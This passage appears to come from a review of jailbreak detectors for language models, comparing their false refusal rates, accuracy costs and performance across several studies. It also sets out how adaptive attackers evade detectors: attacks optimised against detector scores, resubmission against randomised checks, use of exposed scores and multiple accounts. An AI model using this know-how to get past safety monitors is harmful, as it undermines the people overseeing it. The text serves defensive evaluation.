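| Gradient Cuff | Refusals and their estimated gradient | 5% | 12% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Gradients over the weights | 4% | 9% | 71% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations along a refusal direction | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 6% | 4% | 95% |
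| SaP | Activations inside a learned safe region | 4% | 3% | 73% |

Zhang and colleagues write that false refusals rose sharply for most detectors, which is true of four of the seven. HiddenDetect's rate hardly changed, and SmoothLLM and SaP flagged slightly fewer prompts than before. The paper attributes the increases to detectors misclassifying harmless prompts that share keywords with harmful ones. That fits GradSafe, which other researchers have found to be sensitive to wording, but it is a less obvious explanation for SelfDefend, which uses a language model to read the prompt and still did worst.

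Zhang and colleagues' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. It flagged 2% of the pseudo-malicious prompts and caught 95% of the attacks. However, a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were pseudo-malicious, which gave it an advantage over the detectors in the table. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other detectors such prompts, labelled as harmless, Gradient Cuff's false refusal rate on pseudo-malicious prompts fell from 12% to 8%, but its detection rate also fell, from 90% to 85%. SelfDefend's false refusal rate fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection.

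A detector's false refusal rate depends as much on its threshold as on its method. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of guardrails for encrypted prompts, GradSafe flagged only two of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (0.2%), compared with 9% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The study attributes the low rate to a permissive detection rule, which would also let more attacks through.

A defence that rarely refuses ordinary prompts can still refuse many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested Self-Reminder and Robust Prompt Optimization on diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer in steps instead of writing it word by word. Both defences refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to about 20.6% and 28.3%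 respectively.

Detectors can also flag harmless text that has no alarming words. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that look for hidden instructions in the data an AI agent retrieves from its tools. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in a test of agents. An agent may need several outputs to finish a task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop the task, so the detector would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

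Newer guard models can flag fewer harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Arbiter, described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe questions in XSTest, compared with nearly 13% for GradSafe.

### Erase-and-Check at its worst

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, Erase-and-Check refused 98.8% of harmless prompts on Llama 2 and 86.2% on Vicuna. On Llama 2, it stopped only 86.5% of attacks, a lower rate than its refusals of harmless prompts. Most of the attacks it missed were in Base64, which Llama 2 rarely classified as harmful.

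The set-up explains much of this. Hu and colleagues used the protected model itself as the safety filter, and they chose the version of Erase-and-Check that looks for a block of added text anywhere in the prompt. This meant checking up to 109 pieces of each prompt, and a single flag was enough to block it. If the filter wrongly flagged each piece 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a false refusal would be

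$$1 - 0.98^{109} \approx 0.89$$

If errors were independent, a rate of 4% per piece would give 98.8%, the figure for Llama 2. But the pieces of one prompt share most of their text, so the filter's actual error rate per piece was probably higher. Chat models can be that unreliable as filters. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 2 directly whether ToxicChat prompts were safe, it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones, judging by its published scores.

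These figures describe one demanding configuration. The suffix version needs only 21 checks for a 20-token suffix, and with an error rate of 2% per check it would refuse about 35% of harmless prompts under the same assumption. A filter trained for the task, such as Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT, might make fewer errors. But to keep the guarantee, an operator must still block any prompt that is flagged even once.

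### Blocked questions and altered questions

Researchers also measure the effect on ordinary use with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Padakandla and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with several defences:

| Defence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1% |
| SafeQuant | 54.1% |
| GradSafe | 42.6% |
| Gradient Cuff | 35.0% |

A defence can lower this score by blocking questions or by altering them. If it blocks a share $b$ of the questions and the model gets a share $a$ of the rest right, the score is

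$$(1-b)\,a$$

GradSafe and Gradient Cuff do not change the prompts they allow, so $a$ should stay near 54.1% and the loss should come from blocked questions. This implies that GradSafe blocked about 21% of the questions and Gradient Cuff about 35%, which are very high rates for exam questions.

Hu and colleagues found a much smaller loss for Gradient Cuff. Vicuna scored 46.2% on MMLU with Gradient Cuff and 48.7% with a perplexity filter. The two studies may differ because they used different thresholds. MMLU scores also poorly predict how a defence treats harmless prompts that look malicious. SafeQuant didn't lower the MMLU score, but judging by the published precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about a third more safe XSTest questions than GradSafe.

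SmoothLLM loses accuracy by altering questions. In Hu and colleagues' tests it refused almost no harmless prompts, but its MMLU scores were far below those of the other defences:

| Model | Perplexity filter | Gradient Cuff | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.1% | 37.8% | 27.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 30.3% |

SmoothLLM left Llama 2's accuracy little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Hu and colleagues had it replace 20% of the characters in each copy, which is enough to make many questions unintelligible. Replacing fewer characters would do less damage but also give weaker protection against adversarial suffixes.

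Users can reword a question after a refusal, but they may not realise that an answer is unreliable because the defence garbled their question. SmoothLLM's false refusal rate of 0% on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence of how well honest users fare. The same is true of false refusal rates for any defence that rewrites prompts or weakens their embeddings, though most of these defences damage the text less.

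Damaging a question can also lower a defence's attack success rate without making the model more likely to refuse. When GPT-4 rather than a keyword search judged the answers, SmoothLLM's attack success rate on Llama 2 was 1.9%, slightly below Gradient Cuff's 2.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that many of the requests SmoothLLM altered had lost their harmful meaning, so the model answered them harmlessly.

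### Guards that recognise the template

A harmless question can look like an attack because of the text around it. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested commercial and open-source guards on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised as jailbreaks. Most of these guards are trained classifiers, which can also learn to rely on a prompt's surface features.

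LLM Guard caught about 80% of the harmful questions in jailbreak form but almost none of the plain ones, and it caught no plain ones in nine of the eleven harm categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. (The paper's summary table has the headings for these two rates swapped, as its breakdown by type of harm shows.) Meta's Prompt Guard caught 54.5% of the questions in jailbreak form and 4.9% of the plain ones. GPT-4, with a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, caught about 87% of both. GPT-4 had helped label the test set, which may have given it a small advantage.

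The researchers' blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that the guards flagged jailbreak templates even when they contained only a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Its claim that the guards flagged every question in a template is too strong, because LLM Guard missed a fifth of the disguised harmful questions and Prompt Guard missed nearly half. Still, a guard that blocks the recipe request but allows an undisguised question about making a bomb is responding more to the template than to the request.

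This is partly because LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, and their operators may expect the protected model to refuse plain harmful questions itself. Some operators might want to block every jailbreak template. LLM Guard did well on PAIR's elaborate prompts but caught none of the requests in Base64 or hexadecimal, which are also disguises. This is stronger evidence that it had learned to recognise particular forms of jailbreak.

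Mariaccia and colleagues' headline false positive rates, 0.0% for LLM Guard and 0.6% for Prompt Guard, cover only plain harmless prompts. They left out harmless questions in jailbreak templates because they considered the right response ambiguous, so the rates don't measure how often these tools flag such questions.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, includes those questions and counts them as harmless. The median false refusal rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general language models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form. Such requests are probably uncommon in real traffic, so these rates can't simply replace the 3.4% in the calculation for a million prompts.

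Specialised guards did much better on undisguised requests. The best, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of 300 harmless ones, so specialised training does not always produce a detector that ignores content. Among general models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless requests in the jailbreak tests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while its detection rate rose only from 76.6% to 77.7%.

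## Attackers who know the defence

Most published tests of these detectors use attacks prepared against an undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it, so a detector that catches every prompt in a fixed test set can still fail against such an attacker.

### How much the attacker knows

Adaptive attackers differ in how much they know about the defence. Some see only the service's answers, so they send a prompt, note whether the service refuses it and try another version. Others also know the method, perhaps from a published paper, but not the model's weights or the detector's threshold. An attacker who has the weights can run the model and the detector privately and compute any prompt's score before sending it.

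Xu and colleagues call attackers "black-box" if they have access only to a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if they also have its weights and gradients. Jain and colleagues add a "gray-box" level, in which the operator keeps key parts of the defence secret. They consider gray-box robustness the realistic standard for commercial services and white-box robustness only an aspiration. They also note that someone with a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning it, and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

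White-box tests are still useful for closed models, because attackers can develop a prompt on an open model and then use it on a commercial one. GCG suffixes have worked this way.

### The argument from proxies

The case against all these detectors has three premises:

1. A detector measures a proxy for harm, such as improbable wording or a certain kind of gradient, and not harm itself.
2. Some prompts get a harmful answer even though the proxy has the value typical of harmless prompts.
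3. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can find such prompts at an affordable cost.

If all three are true, an informed attacker can get past the detector however well it does on older attacks.

The first premise is plainly true of perplexity. It is less obviously true of gradient methods, which draw on the model's safety training. But GradSafe's results on disguised requests suggest that their signal depends on the model detecting the harm, which a jailbreak can hide.

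Even attacks that nobody designed to fool a detector support the second premise. Semantic jailbreaks pass perplexity filters because they are fluent, and Sheta and Masoudi found that successful Crescendo conversations were hard for GradSafe to distinguish from ordinary ones. Certificates are a partial exception, since Erase-and-Check's guarantee covers any short enough suffix, including one written by someone who knows the method. Outside such guarantees, attackers have an advantage because, as Xu and colleagues note, they need only one route that works, while the defender has to block them all.

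The third premise is the most disputed. A suitable prompt may exist but be too expensive to find.

### Whether two goals cost too much

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence that multiplies the computation an attack needs is worth having, even if it can be beaten in principle. An attacker who knows the defence has to get a harmful answer and avoid detection, and a change that helps with one goal can hurt the other. Searching through text is also slow. Attacks on image classifiers can succeed after a single gradient calculation, whereas the GCG attack in Jain and colleagues' tests had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations.

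Their attempt to get GCG past a perplexity filter supported this. Attacks also optimised for low perplexity almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed filter less often. In the best variant, 52% of attacks worked with no filter in place and 32% passed the windowed filter. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of attacks would have done both, which is no better than sending the plain harmful requests.

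Their other adaptive attacks had mixed results. An attack aimed at retokenisation did no better than ordinary GCG on Vicuna or Guanaco. But an attacker with a paraphraser's weights could make the paraphraser reproduce an attack string exactly, so the attack would still reach the protected model.

Better search methods have since weakened this reply for perplexity filters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports successful versions of GCG and another search-based attack that stay within a perplexity limit, though it calculates perplexity from short sequences of tokens instead of with a large language model. The fluent attacks described earlier also get past perplexity filters.

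The evidence is more mixed for detectors that read a model's internal signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) got past the activation-based detector JBShield up to 53% of the time, although its developers had reported attack success of 0% in some settings. Their best attack on the detector they built to replace it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. How hard it is to meet both goals therefore depends on the detector. Jain and colleagues' reply still has some force, but it may not hold for a detector that nobody has attacked in this way.

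### Gradient Cuff's own tests

Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR, TAP and GCG to attack models protected by Gradient Cuff. The table gives detection rates, including the model's own refusals, with the threshold set for a 5% false refusal rate.

| Model | Attack | Ordinary version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | PAIR | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna | TAP | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 89.2% | 88.0% |
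| Llama 2 | PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 | TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% |

On Vicuna, the adapted PAIR more than doubled the share of prompts that got through, from 30.6% to 64.4%. The other changes were small. With 100 prompts per attack, chance could explain the five-point change for TAP on Llama 2 but not the 34-point change for PAIR on Vicuna.

It is unclear why PAIR gained so much on Vicuna when TAP, a similar attack, gained almost nothing. GCG may have failed to improve because its search relies on exact gradients, which are not available for Gradient Cuff's score. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the adapted attacks tended to reduce the size of the estimated gradient, as intended. A different search method might reduce it further.

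They also ran the adapted attacks against SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff stopped 1.9 times as many of the PAIR prompts as SmoothLLM and 1.8 times as many as the perplexity filter, so those two each stopped about 19%. The perplexity filter did best against the adapted GCG, whose suffixes were still gibberish. But the attacks had been adapted to Gradient Cuff, so these figures don't show how well SmoothLLM or the perplexity filter would do against an attacker who knew about them.

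### What defenders can learn from attacking their own work

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whoever carried it out, so Hu and colleagues' result for PAIR on Vicuna is solid evidence against their own defence, Gradient Cuff. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because someone with more time or a better method might succeed. Defenders know their own method well, which helps them design a relevant attack, but they have little incentive to keep improving the attack once the defence withstands it.

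*SelfGrader* searched for suffixes that would make its own detector allow harmful prompts, and none worked. But the suffixes hardly strengthened the hand-written jailbreaks they were added to, so the search may have been weak.

Defences often do worse when outside researchers attack them harder than their developers did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

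### GradSafe and SafeQuant

Xie and colleagues did not test GradSafe against attacks by people who know how it works. They acknowledged that releasing their code might help people develop such attacks, but said the detector could be improved in several ways.

The *SelfGrader* study later tested GradSafe against three automated attacks that adjust their prompts according to the responses of the model and the detector. On Llama 3 8B, GradSafe let through 53% of the prompts from one attack, and 9% of attempts got a harmful answer. GradSafe ran out of memory on the other two attacks.

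In their paper on the MTK detector, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector. They adapted GCG separately to GradSafe, to three detectors that read hidden activations and to MTK itself. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly refused about 5% of harmless prompts. In the table, an "undetected jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a harmful answer and escapes the detector.

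| Detector | Detection rate, Llama 2 | Undetected jailbreaks, Llama 2 | Detection rate, Vicuna | Undetected jailbreaks, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

On Vicuna, all four older detectors failed completely. On Llama 2, HiddenDetect flagged 4% of the attacks and 9% of the harmless prompts, so an attack was less likely to be flagged than a harmless one. GradSafe did slightly better there, but it had caught 71% of GCG prompts that were not adapted to it. These results are strong evidence for the third premise, since the attacks met both goals at once. They also weaken the idea that a signal from inside the model is inherently harder to fake than one in the text.

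Zhang and colleagues did not test every detector of this kind. They left out Gradient Cuff, SmoothLLM and SafeQuant, although their summary of earlier work lists the first two as offering some robustness to adaptive attacks. They excluded JBShield because it needs examples of jailbreaks for calibration.

No published work seems to have tested SafeQuant against an attacker who knows the defence. Padakandla and colleagues did not adapt any of their attacks to the detector. They argue that their gradient patterns reflect something more fundamental than the refusal behaviour that Gradient Cuff measures. GradSafe's failure is a reason for doubt, because SafeQuant starts from the same loss, but SafeQuant's masking and clustering would make its score harder to attack directly.

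### How far to trust the result for MTK

MTK's advantage over the other detectors may be smaller than it looks. MTK ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours at each layer of the model, and a ranking changes in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow its gradient. Zhang and colleagues could attack the other detectors' scores directly, but had to use an approximation for MTK. Jain and colleagues describe image-classifier defences that stalled the usual attacks in a similar way, until researchers broke them by changing how the attacks searched.

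Zhang and colleagues made a serious attempt on Llama 2, trying three approximations at nine settings each. The rate of undetected jailbreaks never exceeded 19%. MTK's detection rate ranged from 29% to 100%, but the lowest rate came at a setting where only 21% of the attacks worked on the model. However, the samples may have been small. For two of the three approximations, nearly all the published detection rates are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 prompts per setting. One prompt would then change the rate by almost five percentage points.

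Zhang and colleagues also assume that success and detection are independent when they calculate rates of undetected jailbreaks. This makes no difference for the older detectors on Vicuna, which detected nothing. For MTK on Vicuna, 88% of attacks worked and 15% escaped detection. The share that did both could be from 3% to 15%, and the published 13% is near the top of that range. For MTK on Llama 2, the share could be from zero to 24%.

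### Secrecy

An operator can keep the detector's weights, threshold and even existence secret. Jain and colleagues note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret model parameters. They also expected their attack on the paraphraser to be much harder without access to its weights, though they did not test this.

However, attackers have broken detectors for image classifiers even when the detectors' weights were secret, according to Jain and colleagues. Attackers can also learn about a chatbot's defences from its refusals. They may not know whether the model or a detector blocked a prompt, but they can still learn which wording gets through.

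An attacker who can see a detector's score learns much more. *Beyond the Prompt* tested this on its own detector, ReFuse, with a version of PAIR that received the score after each attempt but never saw the weights. With up to nine attempts per request, 11.11% of the harmful requests succeeded. Operators should therefore at least hide the score, which honest users don't need.

### Randomness

Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM make fresh random changes each time they check a prompt, so even an attacker with the weights cannot predict the exact result. The random variation can hide small improvements in a prompt, which makes the attacker's search noisier. The search also takes more computation. If each of the 513,000 evaluations in Jain and colleagues' budget were a full Gradient Cuff check, the model would have to generate about 56 million answers.

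But an attacker only needs to find a prompt that usually passes, which doesn't require predicting each random change. The adapted PAIR prompts got through Gradient Cuff 64.4% of the time on Vicuna despite the defence's randomness. Because the random changes are new each time, an attacker also gets another chance by resubmitting a prompt. An operator could prevent this by deriving the changes from the prompt's text, so that the same prompt always gets the same result, but the attacker could then change a single word to get a new set of changes.

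### Limits on attempts

The ReFuse result also shows why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 11.11% after nine attempts would mean about 1.3% per attempt and about 73% after 100 attempts. Some requests are probably much harder than others, so the real rate would rise more slowly, but limiting attempts would still help.

Such a limit works best against attackers who depend on the service's answers. It does little against someone who has the weights, or a similar open model, and can search for a jailbreak privately. That person might send the service only one finished prompt. Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts, unless the operator can link the accounts.

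### Monitoring accounts

A detector that checks each prompt separately cannot tell an attacker's first attempt from the fiftieth. One that stores earlier prompts could detect a series of similar requests and block a request that would have passed on its own. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that grouping similar prompts is not enough to stop attackers who repeatedly revise a prompt.

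Monitoring can also help an operator respond after an attack has worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes a system that first looks for toxic answers, which takes little enough compute to do for all traffic. When it finds one, it separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If these also get harmful answers, the operator has found a reusable jailbreak and can retrain the detector to recognise it.

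This would shorten the useful life of a widely shared template. It would probably be less effective against attacks such as PAIR, which reword each request individually and may leave no separate template to extract. The first successful user also gets an answer before the system can react, unless the operator holds back answers until the check is complete.

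## How the defences compare on the same attacks

Most papers test a new defence on their own choice of attacks, models and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies have run several defences on the same prompts. They all found that perplexity filters miss fluent attacks, but they ranked the defences differently.

### Four defences and six attacks

Hu and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests in six ways and ran four defences on two models. The table gives the percentage of prompts stopped, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

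| Model and defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Base64 | Translation | Average | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, perplexity filter | 100 | 1.4 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 43.0 | 53.6 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 55.6 | 0 | 24.8 | 43.0 | 90.8 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 0 |
| Vicuna, Erase-and-Check | 90.8 | 67.2 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| Vicuna, Gradient Cuff | 89.2 | 49.2 | 69.4 | 57.0 | 100 | 81.1 | 74.3 | 3.4 |
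| Llama 2, perplexity filter | 100 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 92.2 | 4.0 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2, SmoothLLM | 93.2 | 88.6 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 54.6 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2, Erase-and-Check | 95.6 | 94.2 | 99.8 | 100 | 29.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama 2, Gradient Cuff | 98.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 80.2 | 94.6 | 88.3 | 2.2 |

Each defence's results vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The perplexity filter stopped every GCG prompt on both models but only 1.4% of the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna, because AutoDAN writes readable text. SmoothLLM stopped none of the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna, and Erase-and-Check stopped 67.2%. However, Erase-and-Check also refused 86.2% of harmless prompts, so it let through a larger share of the AutoDAN prompts (32.8%) than of the harmless ones (13.8%).

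On Llama 2, the perplexity filter let through 96% of Base64 prompts, even though they look like gibberish to a person. A likely reason is that Base64 uses only 64 symbols, so once a model has recognised the encoding, each short token has few options and the text is easier to predict than a GCG suffix.

### The model's own refusals

These figures include the model's own refusals. Llama 2 refuses far more jailbreaks than Vicuna, which makes most of the defences look better on Llama 2. With no defence and GPT-4 as the judge, the six attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time on Vicuna and 16.2% on Llama 2.

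The perplexity filter's results give a rough idea of how many attacks each model refuses without a defence. The filter can only add refusals, so apart from random variation, its refusal rate in the table is an upper limit on the model's own rate. For AutoDAN, that limit is 1.4% on Vicuna and 82.6% on Llama 2. The filter probably flagged few AutoDAN prompts on either model, so nearly all of the 82.6% must be Llama 2's own refusals. Gradient Cuff therefore added about 48 percentage points on Vicuna, but it may have contributed very little to the 84.2% refusal rate on Llama 2.

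A smaller test on two newer models has the same problem. Without any defence, Gemma 7B refused 89% of GCG prompts optimised for Vicuna, and Qwen2 7B refused 76%, which left little room for a defence to improve the rate. The Base64 prompts were more informative because the undefended models refused only 1% and 3% of them. Gradient Cuff raised those rates to 66% and 100%, while the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM did not improve them.

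### Llama Guard and SafeDecoding

Hu and colleagues also tested two defences that need training. The first, Llama Guard 2, is a newer version of Meta's guard model. The second, SafeDecoding, fine-tunes a copy of the protected model to refuse harmful requests, then uses the copy's predictions to steer the original model as it generates text.

| Model and defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Base64 | Translation | Average | Harmless refused |
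|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Llama Guard 2 | 73.0 | 83.0 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 49.0 | 97.5 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 91.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 59.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2, Llama Guard 2 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 78.0 | 94.0 | 4.0 | 98.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2, SafeDecoding | 98.0 | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 100 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 8.0 |

On Llama 2, SafeDecoding stopped the most attacks of the defences in the two tables. With a looser threshold, however, Gradient Cuff stopped slightly more attacks and refused fewer harmless prompts. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding refused 28% of harmless prompts, which is too many for most services.

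Llama Guard slightly outperformed Gradient Cuff on Vicuna but fell well behind it on Llama 2, entirely because of the Base64 attack. Without that attack, Llama Guard's average on Llama 2 rises to 90.4%, against 89.9% for Gradient Cuff. Llama Guard needs one pass of an eight-billion-weight model, whereas Gradient Cuff may need 110 answers. An operator who can run a separate guard model and has another way to handle encoded text would get similar protection from Llama Guard with much less computation.

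### A ranking by security, efficiency and utility

Wang and colleagues measured the delay and memory use of 13 guardrails on Llama 3 8B and tested them against nine attacks. They scored each guardrail from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on five measures: delay, memory use, false refusals, attack success and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. They then ranked the guardrails by average score.

| Rank | Guardrail | Attacks that passed it | Attacks that succeeded | Average score |
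|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 0.83 |
| 2 | Llama Guard, on answers | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.79 |
| 5 | Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 14.8% | 0.71 |
| 7 | Llama Guard, on prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% | 0.65 |
| 9 | Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% | 0.62 |
| 10 | GradSafe | 64.0% | 22.4% | 0.59 |
| 12 | SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% | 0.57 |

Without a guardrail, 23.7% of the attacks succeeded. Using no guardrail would score about 0.67 on this scale, ahead of the perplexity filter, GradSafe and SmoothLLM, because it adds no delay, uses no extra memory and blocks no harmless prompts. Those three measures make up three-fifths of the score, so the individual results are more useful to an operator who cares mainly about safety.

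GradSafe caught 36% of the attacks but lowered the attack success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so most of those it caught would have failed on Llama 3 anyway. Gradient Cuff lowered the rate by nearly nine points, more than any other surface-cue or gradient-based defence in the comparison, but it also had the highest false refusal rate of all 13 defences on ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, at 8.3%.

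SmoothLLM appears to make the model less safe only because of one attack, ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns. ActorAttack succeeded 22.7% of the time without a defence and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. The other eight attacks averaged 23.8% without a defence and 23.0% with SmoothLLM. Wang and colleagues suggest that character edits work mainly against suffixes. That would explain why SmoothLLM didn't help against ActorAttack, but not why the success rate almost quadrupled. The judge also counted every ActorAttack prompt that passed SmoothLLM as a success, which happened with only one other attack, GCG, so the measurement may be wrong.

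### GradSafe against trained filters

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, first posted in December 2025 and published in July 2026, compares GradSafe with five filters that do not use gradients. The table gives detection rates for prompts aimed at Vicuna, not counting Vicuna's own refusals. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was used as a filter to judge whether each prompt was harmful.

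| Attack | GradSafe | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 78% | 76% | 99% |
| PAIR | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| TAP | 86% | 84% | 98% |
| AdvPrompter | 94% | 93% | 98% |
| DrAttack | 17% | 59% | 97% |
| DeepInception | 15% | 87% | 99% |
| ReNeLLM | 1% | 86% | 97% |
| CodeChameleon | 0% | 35% | 97% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 12% | 6% | 14% |

GradSafe did about as well as Llama Guard on the first four attacks. AdvPrompter, for example, uses a trained language model to add a readable suffix and leaves the request itself visible. GradSafe did far worse when the attack split the request, encoded it or placed it inside another task or story, as DeepInception and ReNeLLM do. Llama Guard did better on all of these attacks and flagged half as many harmless prompts as GradSafe.

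The researchers conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. But one of the filters they tested, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detections do little to support this conclusion. The result for o3 is better evidence, since o3 caught at least 92% of every attack in the table.

Prompt Guard ranked first in the survey by Wang and colleagues, where it had a low false refusal rate. It sorts text into three classes: benign, injected instructions and jailbreaks. The two studies may have treated the injected class differently. Counting every "injected" label as an attack could flag almost any direct instruction, including a harmless one.

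### The August 2026 audit

The studies above used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion. Its 100 semantic jailbreaks came mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub and were not adapted to any defence. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked some of its judgements.

Without a defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. The table shows attack success rates under the five defences that handle single prompts.

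| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

None of the defences helped much on average, partly because four of the models resisted every attack without one. Only Phi-4 and Granite could improve. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence, and undefended Qwen was safer than Granite with any of the five defences.

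The sixth defence, Sequential Monitors, monitors a whole conversation. The auditors tested it with requests spread over four turns. The method's developers had not specified a rule for raising an alarm, so the auditors used the same kind of running total that Alshaalan and Rodrigues use for entropy. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 12.1% of those. DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt, was jailbroken 75.7% of the time. The auditors ran no multi-turn test without the monitor, so these results don't show whether it prevented any jailbreaks. They also report a false positive rate of 15.1%, but this seems to cover failed attacks, and flagging those does not harm honest users.

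### Whether SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe

The auditors single out Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% as damage that SmoothLLM caused. They suggest that scattered typos leave the meaning of a semantic jailbreak intact but make the text less like the requests Phi-4 learned to refuse. They call this rise the largest single-prompt effect in the study, although Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing is twice as large in percentage points.

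The perplexity results are a reason to doubt the claim. The perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, yet the attack success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% with it in place. By the audit's statistical test, this fall is stronger evidence of a real effect than SmoothLLM's rise ($\chi^2$ of about 5.9, compared with 4.6).

A second rule in the same filter, based on a "token ratio" that the paper does not define, might explain some of the fall. It blocked 803 of the 3,000 trials, or about 27%. Removing 27% of the prompts at random would lower Phi-4's rate to about 18% and Granite's to about 41%, but the actual rates were 11% and 52%. If the rule blocked the same prompts for every model, it must have caught about 13 of the 24 that worked on Phi-4 but only about four of the 56 that worked on Granite, which is possible but unlikely.

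Blocking also cannot explain why Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0% to 5% under the same filter, because a filter that only removes prompts cannot create a successful attack. The auditors probably generated new answers for this test, and these differed from the old ones.

The problem is clearer with Erase-and-Check. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the protected model sees either the original prompt or nothing, so the defence cannot raise the jailbreak success rate. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11%. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a rise, so the runs may also have differed in their settings or in how the auditors implemented the defence. In 91 trials, for instance, the jailbreak succeeded even though the safety filter had flagged every version of the prompt. Kumar and colleagues' rule would have blocked those prompts.

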